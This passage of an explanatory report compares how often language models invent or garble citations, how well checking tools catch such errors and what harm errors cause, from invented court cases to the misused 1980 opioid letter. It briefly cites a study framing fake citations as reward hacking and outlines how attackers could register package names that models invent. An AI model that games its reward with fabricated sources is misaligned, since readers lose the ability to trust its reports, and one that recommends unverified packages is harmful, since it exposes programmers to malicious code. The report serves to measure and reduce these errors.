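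The gap shrank from 27 percentage points (100% versus 73%) to six (16% versus 10%), but the ratio of the higher rate to the lower rose from about 1.4 to 1.6. The study was too small to settle whether the remaining difference is real, since it had only a 56% chance of detecting a gap of that size.

The rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, because 45 of the questions mentioned something invented to test whether the models would treat it as real. The overall rate also includes 78 answers that counted as hallucinated only because the software's request to a database had failed. Leaving those out lowers the rate to 74.2% but hardly changes the models' ranking.

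### When one rate is enough

Sometimes the ranking of models stays the same however strictly one counts errors. In Seifi and Seyfi's study, two experts graded each reference from fully accurate to completely fabricated without knowing which model had written it. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.91. The models had no web search.

| References with | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-5.3 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
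| Any inaccuracy | 23% | 69% | 73% |
| A major error or worse | 10% | 44% | 66% |
| Complete fabrication | 8% | 27% | 50% |

DeepSeek is the most accurate of the three models in every row, so any one row would be enough to identify it as the best. The order of the other two is less certain. Grok's rate of any inaccuracy is only four points above GPT-5.3's, and even the 23-point difference in fabrication narrowly misses statistical significance. The overall order also does not hold for some topics. On dangerously high pressure in the skull, all ten of Grok's references were accurate, compared with one of GPT-5.3's ten.

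A made-up example shows how an order can reverse. Two models each write 1,000 references.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Invented references | 40 | 10 |
| References with a detail error | 60 | 140 |
| Error rate | 10% | 15% |
| Penalty if an invention costs 2 and a detail error 1 | 140 | 160 |
| Penalty if an invention costs 5 and a detail error 1 | 260 | 190 |

Model A has the lower error rate, but it invents four times as many references. If an invention costs $w$ times as much as a detail error, A is worse when

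$$40w + 60 > 10w + 140 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad w > \frac{80}{30} \approx 2.7$$

An author who can fix a wrong year in seconds but needs an hour to replace an invented source would prefer Model B.

The order could not have reversed if A had invented ten references or fewer. As with translation errors, if worse errors never get smaller penalties, A's total penalty can't be higher than B's when A has no more errors than B at or above each level of severity. DeepSeek-V3 meets this condition against both of the other models. If A has fewer errors in total but more above some level, B will always come out ahead if the errors above that level are weighted heavily enough.

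One error rate is also enough to compare two models that make the same mix of errors, because their errors are then equally serious on average. The rate can still mislead when most errors are of one kind, because the rarer errors may count for much more. Under the weights in the NOHARM medical benchmark, a severe harm counts 24 times as much as a mild one. If 4% of a model's errors are severe and the rest are mild, the severe ones account for half of its penalty.

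Knowing only two models' error rates is rarely enough to rule out a change in their ranking once errors are weighted by severity. If the worst kind of error is five times as serious as the mildest, Model A is certain to stay ahead only if Model B makes at least five times as many errors. This assumes that both models are scored in the same unit, since scoring whole references instead of fields reversed the ranking of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

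The condition covers only the errors a study counts. In Liu and colleagues' test of web-searching chatbots, Claude had the most detail errors, at 5.9% of matched citations, and all 23 of the citations that matched no publication. ChatGPT had detail errors in 1.5% and Gemini in 0.2%. Gemini was therefore the most accurate, however much worse an untraceable citation is than a wrong year. But it cited only 3.9 studies per answer, compared with ChatGPT's 15.8, and found 17% of the studies that the Cochrane reviewers had included, compared with ChatGPT's 63%. A doctor who wanted to see most of the relevant trials would do better with ChatGPT, even if a few page numbers were wrong.

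## Which kinds of error do most damage

Conferences and courts react most visibly to invented sources. The chairs of ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, rejected 647 submissions outright for fabricated references. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (Li, Lin and Ma, 2026) collected 807 of those references, so at least three quarters of the submissions supplied only one. The preprint server arXiv now threatens to ban researchers who use hallucinated references (*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr, 2026).

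Magesh and colleagues argued that misgrounded legal citations, which point to a real source that doesn't support the claim, may be more dangerous than invented cases, because a quick search won't expose them. Liu and colleagues, who defined nine kinds of support error in scholarly papers, claim only that such errors are harder to detect automatically. That doesn't by itself show that they do more harm, since people may not be relying on the errors that go unnoticed.

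### Four factors

The expected harm from one kind of error is roughly

$$H = n \cdot u \cdot r \cdot c$$

where $n$ is the number of such errors, $u$ is the chance that an error goes unnoticed, $r$ is the chance that someone then relies on it, and $c$ is the average cost when they do. The numbers in this table are assumed, and describe 1,000 references in a set of reports.

| | Invented source | Real source, false support | Wrong page number |
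|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 40 | 10 | 100 |
| Chance that nobody notices | 20% | 80% | 90% |
| Chance that someone then relies on it | 10% | 25% | 5% |
| Cost if they do | 20 hours | 20 hours | 12 minutes |
| Expected harm | 16 hours | 40 hours | 0.9 hours |

Support errors are the rarest kind here but do the most harm. This result depends on the assumptions. If half of the invented sources went unnoticed instead of a fifth, they would also take up 40 hours.

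The formula also leaves out the time people spend on the errors they catch. Suppose each one takes an hour to deal with. Readers catch 32 of the 40 invented sources, which brings the total for invented sources to 48 hours. They catch only two of the ten support errors, which brings that total to 42 hours. Invented sources now have the higher total, mainly because of the time spent on the ones readers catch.

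In published medical papers, support errors are probably much more common than invented references. Baethge and Jergas estimated that 8.0% of quotations had a major error, while Zhao and colleagues estimated that 0.27% of references in PubMed Central in August 2025 were invented. The first rate is about 30 times the second, but it comes from human-written papers and counts quotations, not references.

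An audit in *The Lancet*, which Badalova and Mayr summarise, suggests an even larger ratio. It found 4,046 fabrications among about 97 million references in PubMed Central, or 0.004%. But it covered only references with a DOI or PubMed number, so it would miss any invented source without one. It also flagged a reference only if the number led to a different paper and the title could not be found anywhere. The audit found that the share of affected papers rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026.

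### What checkers catch and miss

The chance that an error goes unnoticed depends partly on checking software. *CiteAudit*, the benchmark for such software, mixes 3,586 correct references with real references altered to contain an error. Of the altered ones, 1,000 have a wrong title, 1,000 have wrong authors and 500 have wrong metadata (the venue, year or identifier). GPT-5.2 caught 91.4% of the errors and flagged no correct references. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 99% but also flagged 94% of the correct references.

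The benchmark reports one recall figure per model for all three kinds of error combined, which hides how recall differs between kinds. GPT-5.2 missed 216 errors, which could include anywhere from none to 43% of the 500 metadata errors. Llama 3.3 70B missed 1,412 errors. At most 500 of those were metadata errors, so it missed at least 912 of the 2,000 wrong titles and author lists.

GPT-5.2 did much worse on faulty references from real manuscripts. It caught 78% of them but also flagged nearly half of the correct references, and about four in five of its warnings were false. CiteAudit's checker caught every error in both tests and flagged only 3% to 5% of correct references, but the tests also come from CiteAudit.

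Li and colleagues do give results by field. They changed one field in each of 1,156 real references and tested whether several systems could identify the error. The table shows how often each system identified the kind of error correctly. CiteTracer is their own checker.

| Wrong field | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | CiteTracer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 90.5% | 75.0% | 19.5% | 100% |
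| Authors | 88.9% | 54.5% | 25.8% | 99.0% |
| Venue | 92.4% | 94.9% | 53.3% | 99.5% |
| Year | 98.5% | 94.9% | 69.7% | 95.4% |
| Identifier | 98.5% | 99.5% | 47.0% | 100% |
| Pages, volume, publisher or place | 94.0% | 89.8% | 19.3% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 and Claude did best on identifiers, worst on authors and second worst on titles. This is unfortunate because a wrong author list takes credit away from real people, while most readers can work around a wrong year. The models may have done worse on titles and authors simply because those errors were subtler, as some replaced a single word of a title or added one name to a list.

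Wholly invented references should be easier to catch, because they usually have several faults. CiteTracer flagged 929 of 957 references that two conferences had rejected as fabricated, and marked the other 28 as uncertain. It found an average of 2.24 kinds of error in each one it flagged. (This test contained no correct references, so it says nothing about false alarms.)

Fabricated references that pass a checker tend to look like real papers. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) describes six that its checker marked as verified, all with titles that nearly matched a real paper's. Two also had matching authors. For another two, the software couldn't read the authors' names and used the title's score instead, so the missing information made the reference look more reliable.

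Badalova and Mayr tested five free tools on 104 references, 33 of which had problems. RefChecker caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 correct references. HalluCiteChecker raised the fewest false alarms (20) but missed 15 of the 33 problem references. A tool that flags half of all correct references may do little to reduce unnoticed errors, because users soon learn to ignore it.

Matching a reference to a database can't reveal a support error. Partly for this reason, automatic lookups in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) agreed with human labels for only 46% of a sample. Software that reads the source does much better. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a test on 6,350 false citations in 254 fields, where accuracy was almost perfect for freely available sources and between 66% and 80%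 for paywalled ones. Support errors are therefore becoming easier to catch when the cited paper is open, provided someone runs the check.

That proviso also applies to invented citations. Searching for a title takes seconds, yet Zhao and colleagues found that most invented references in bioRxiv preprints remain after journal publication. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) suggests a reason, based on papers from computational linguistics conferences. Most affected papers contain only a few invented references among many genuine ones, and reviewers have little chance of spotting them outside their own specialty. Lawyers have a stronger incentive to check, because exposing an invented case can discredit the other side. The argument that invented citations are less dangerous because they are easy to expose is therefore stronger for courts than for journals.

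### Invented cases and invented packages

An invented case wastes time even when a court catches it. The first well-known American example was *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023. According to UNC Law Library, the judge attached a copy of one invented decision, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, to the opinion that punished the lawyers. The two main legal databases, Westlaw and Lexis, both imported the text of the invented decision and added links to the other invented cases it cited. They took a few days to remove it.

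Only one other court has cited the false case since, in a decision disciplining a lawyer for the same kind of mistake. But courts and legal databases now take standing precautions. By June 2026, Lexis had put warnings on 889 decisions that discuss suspect citations, and Westlaw on 797. In May, Florida's Supreme Court changed its rules to require people filing documents to verify that their authorities exist and are cited accurately. UNC Law Library describes the checking as a burden on court staff but doesn't estimate the hours it takes.

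When a model invents the name of a software package, the error is usually obvious and does little harm, because the installer can't find the package and stops. But almost anyone can register an unused name in a public registry, and models often repeat the names they invent. Someone could therefore register one of these names and publish harmful code under it. The installation would then succeed, with no error message to warn a programmer who trusted the model.

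Krishna and colleagues describe this attack but report no confirmed case of it. They do show that people register misleading package names. In the registry for the language Ruby, `langchain` appears to have no connection with the official project, whose package is `langchainrb`, though that alone doesn't make it malicious. Someone has also registered `arangodb` there as a harmless placeholder, with a note telling programmers they should have checked whether the package ChatGPT suggested was real.

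Of the four factors, the frequency of invented package names is well measured, and the possible harm is high because a malicious package could steal passwords. The chance that an attacker has registered the particular name a model invents is unknown. If that chance is small, multiplying the invention rate by the damage from a serious breach would greatly overstate the harm.

### When a wrong detail matters

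A wrong year or page does little harm if the rest of the reference still leads to the source. *CiteAudit* accepts missing page numbers and small differences in year between a preprint and its published version. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* goes further and counts a citation to a real work as real even if it gives the wrong year or venue.

The same slip can matter more when the reader depends on that detail. Suppose a report cites a hospital's 2019 annual statistics but means the 2020 edition. Both editions have the same title, so a reader who looks up the reference will find the wrong figures and have no reason to suspect an error. A wrong DOI can similarly mislead by opening an unrelated paper.

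Some detail errors harm people other than the reader. When a citation gives a real title the wrong authors, the real authors lose credit and others appear to have written something they didn't. Denny and colleagues think the people wrongly named in the references they found probably don't know. Li and colleagues add that search engines can pick up and spread the faulty entry.

Studies disagree about how to label a reference that gives a real title with another paper's authors. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* counts it as fabricated because no work has both that title and those authors. A severity weight for "fabrication" would then penalise this reference as heavily as one to a paper that never existed, although its real title still leads readers to evidence.

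### A real letter and the opioid crisis

The best-documented case of serious harm linked to a support error began with a genuine source, a five-sentence letter by Jane Porter and Hershel Jick of Boston University that *The New England Journal of Medicine* published in 1980. Porter and Jick had examined the records of 39,946 hospital patients, about a third of whom had received narcotics (Becker and Fiellin, 2017, *Limited evidence, faulty reasoning, and potential for a global opioid crisis*). According to *Pain Therapy Guided by Purpose and Perspective*, they found four cases of addiction among those 11,882 patients, or about one in 3,000.

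The letter was evidence about people who received opioids during short hospital stays. It couldn't show what would happen to people who took them at home for months for a bad back or arthritis. Many doctors and researchers cited it without making that distinction.

In 2017 the same journal published *A 1980 Letter on the Risk of Opioid Addiction*, in which a Canadian team examined every citation of the letter they could find. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *A cautionary tale*, authors had cited the letter 608 times by the end of March 2017, and 72% of the citations used it as evidence that opioid treatment rarely led to addiction. In 81%, the authors didn't mention that the patients were in hospital. Annual citations had more than doubled in 1996, around the time the opioid OxyContin came onto the market. CBS News reported that one article claimed pain patients with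 no history of abuse were "literally at no risk for addiction".

Neither percentage is quite an error rate, because an author could accurately cite the letter as evidence that addiction was rare among hospital patients, or could leave out the hospital setting when citing it for some other point. The clearest misuse is citing the letter as evidence of low risk without mentioning the hospital setting. The 72% corresponds to 439 citations, and The Washington Times (2017) reports that 491 left out the hospital setting. These add up to 322 more than the total of 608, so at least 322 citations (53%) misused the letter in this way.

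*Pain Therapy Guided by Purpose and Perspective* repeats the 2017 analysis's figures inaccurately. It says that 439 authors cited the letter as proof that addiction was rare in *long-term* opioid therapy, but the category in the analysis was patients treated with opioids, with no mention of how long.

The Canadian researchers believe the pattern contributed to the opioid crisis by easing doctors' worries about addiction (WNYC's *Doctor Who Wrote 1980 Letter On Painkillers Regrets*). In their letter, they put US deaths from prescription opioids between 1999 and 2015 at more than 183,000.

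No one knows how many of those deaths had anything to do with the false citations. Becker and Fiellin think the letter alone is unlikely to have had a profound effect on care, and see it as one example of how drug companies and others influenced doctors. The companies could also point to other studies, including one that found no addiction among 10,000 burn patients. *The opioid industry's use of scientific evidence to advance claims* draws on documents showing how scientific articles reached doctors through sales staff, industry-funded courses and official guidelines. Without the 1980 letter, the same channels could have carried the same message with different citations.

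The case still shows why a support error can do so much damage. The letter is real, so someone who checked only its title, authors and journal would have found nothing wrong. Each new citation also made the claim look better established. *The New England Journal of Medicine* took 37 years to attach a warning that authors had "heavily and uncritically" cited the letter.

This support error, in which AI played no part, is remembered because the consequences were unusually bad. Most misread papers never influence a prescription. The case therefore sets a rough upper end for the harm a support error can do, but it is very weak evidence about the average.

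### What courts punish

Court decisions could help to set severity weights if courts punished errors according to the harm they do. Charlotin's database lists the kinds of error and the outcome for each case. The table below is a count of 100 entries, for decisions dated 4 to 17 November 2025 and 9 to 23 January 2026. A penalty here means a fine, a costs order, a referral to a professional body, a struck filing, a dismissal or a similar order. Warnings, reprimands, orders to explain and refusals to consider the argument don't count.

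| Who used AI | Penalties where something was invented | Penalties where nothing was invented |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 14 of 37 | 3 of 4 |
| People representing themselves | 6 of 48 | 0 of 9 |

(The other two entries involve an expert witness and a judge. Some entries don't make clear whether a dismissal was a punishment.)

Whether the filer is a lawyer seems to matter more than the kind of error. Courts penalised 41% of the lawyers and 11% of the people who filed without one, presumably because lawyers have a professional duty to check. The numbers in the last column are too small to show that courts treat lawyers' support errors more harshly than their inventions. Judges are also less likely to notice or record a mild support error, so the four cases are probably unusually serious.

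A lawyer can face a severe penalty without inventing anything. In *Matter of Matos*, a New York court publicly censured a lawyer whose only recorded errors were three misrepresented cases. In *Tolbert v. State*, a lawyer in Georgia used false quotations, misrepresented a case and relied on another that a later court had overturned. The court referred the lawyer to the state bar, ordered extra training and required the lawyer to give the client a copy of the decision.

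Only four entries, including *Tolbert*, mention overturned or repealed law, and all four also list other errors. In *Lewis v. Eagle County*, a lawyer cited a repealed law along with four invented and four misrepresented authorities, and had to pay a $3,000 fine and $25,000 in costs. In *Riverchase v. Goldwyn*, someone without a lawyer relied on one overturned case and three invented ones and received a warning. The entries don't show how much the outdated law contributed to either outcome. They also can't show what happens when nobody notices that a rule is out of date or doesn't apply, as when a person misses a chance to appeal because a chatbot gave the wrong deadline.

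Penalties vary widely even for the same error. Three lawyers in the January entries each cited one invented case and had no other recorded fault. One got a warning, one was referred to the bar, and one got no penalty. The last, in *Gharavi v. Google*, had taken the citation from Bloomberg Law, and the court found the mistake inadvertent.

Courts seem to be more lenient with some people who admit or correct their errors. In *Grimmer v. Citibank*, a man representing himself cited four nonexistent cases, then admitted using an AI drafting tool and apologised. The court dismissed his complaint but declined to pursue sanctions, giving his apology as one reason. In *David v. George Chiala Farms*, the court noted that the lawyer had corrected the errors in later filings, and issued only a reprimand. But in *Smith v. Santander*, the plaintiff got permission to file an index verifying the cited cases,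 and the index contained more false citations. The entry records no penalty.

Only a handful of the 100 entries describe what the filer did afterwards, so we can't tell from them whether candour or the kind of error has more influence. UNC Law Library, which has followed these cases since 2023, says that courts' responses depend on the responsible person's conduct and how widespread the errors are. Both are reasonable grounds for punishment, but neither measures harm. For example, a careless lawyer may deserve a larger fine for citing an invented case that fooled nobody than a careful lawyer would for an honest misreading that made a client lose.

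An error can do the most direct harm when it is in a court's own decision, because an order binds the parties as soon as it takes effect and somebody is almost certain to rely on it. Colombia's Supreme Court quashed an order in which a judge had used two false quotations. According to Charlotin's entry, none of the cases in the order were invented.

### What nobody has measured

None of the studies here follows a sample of each kind of error to its consequences. There are good estimates of how often models invent references and packages, and rougher ones of how often authors misrepresent their sources. Tests of checking software give some idea of which errors go unnoticed, but they mostly use planted errors and don't measure what a busy reader finds.

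The biggest gap in the evidence is whether people rely on faulty references. Researchers rarely know whether anyone read one, believed the claim attached to it or acted on it, and they rarely record whether the claim was true. A reader may lose ten minutes searching for an invented source attached to a true statement, but if the statement is a false one about a drug dose, someone could be injured.

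Most of the damage figures come from anecdotes about cases that went badly enough to attract attention. The analysis of the 1980 letter comes closest to tracing an error to its harm, because it followed one source through 608 later publications. But it didn't link the claim to individual prescriptions.

A better study could start with published papers that contain known errors of each kind, including wrong details and outdated sources. Researchers could find later papers that repeat the affected claims, ask their authors whether they opened the original source, and check whether any guideline or decision depended on the claim. They would need a comparison group of accurate citations, since people also repeat true claims without reading the source. Severe harm is rare, so a small sample would miss the few errors that cause most of the damage.
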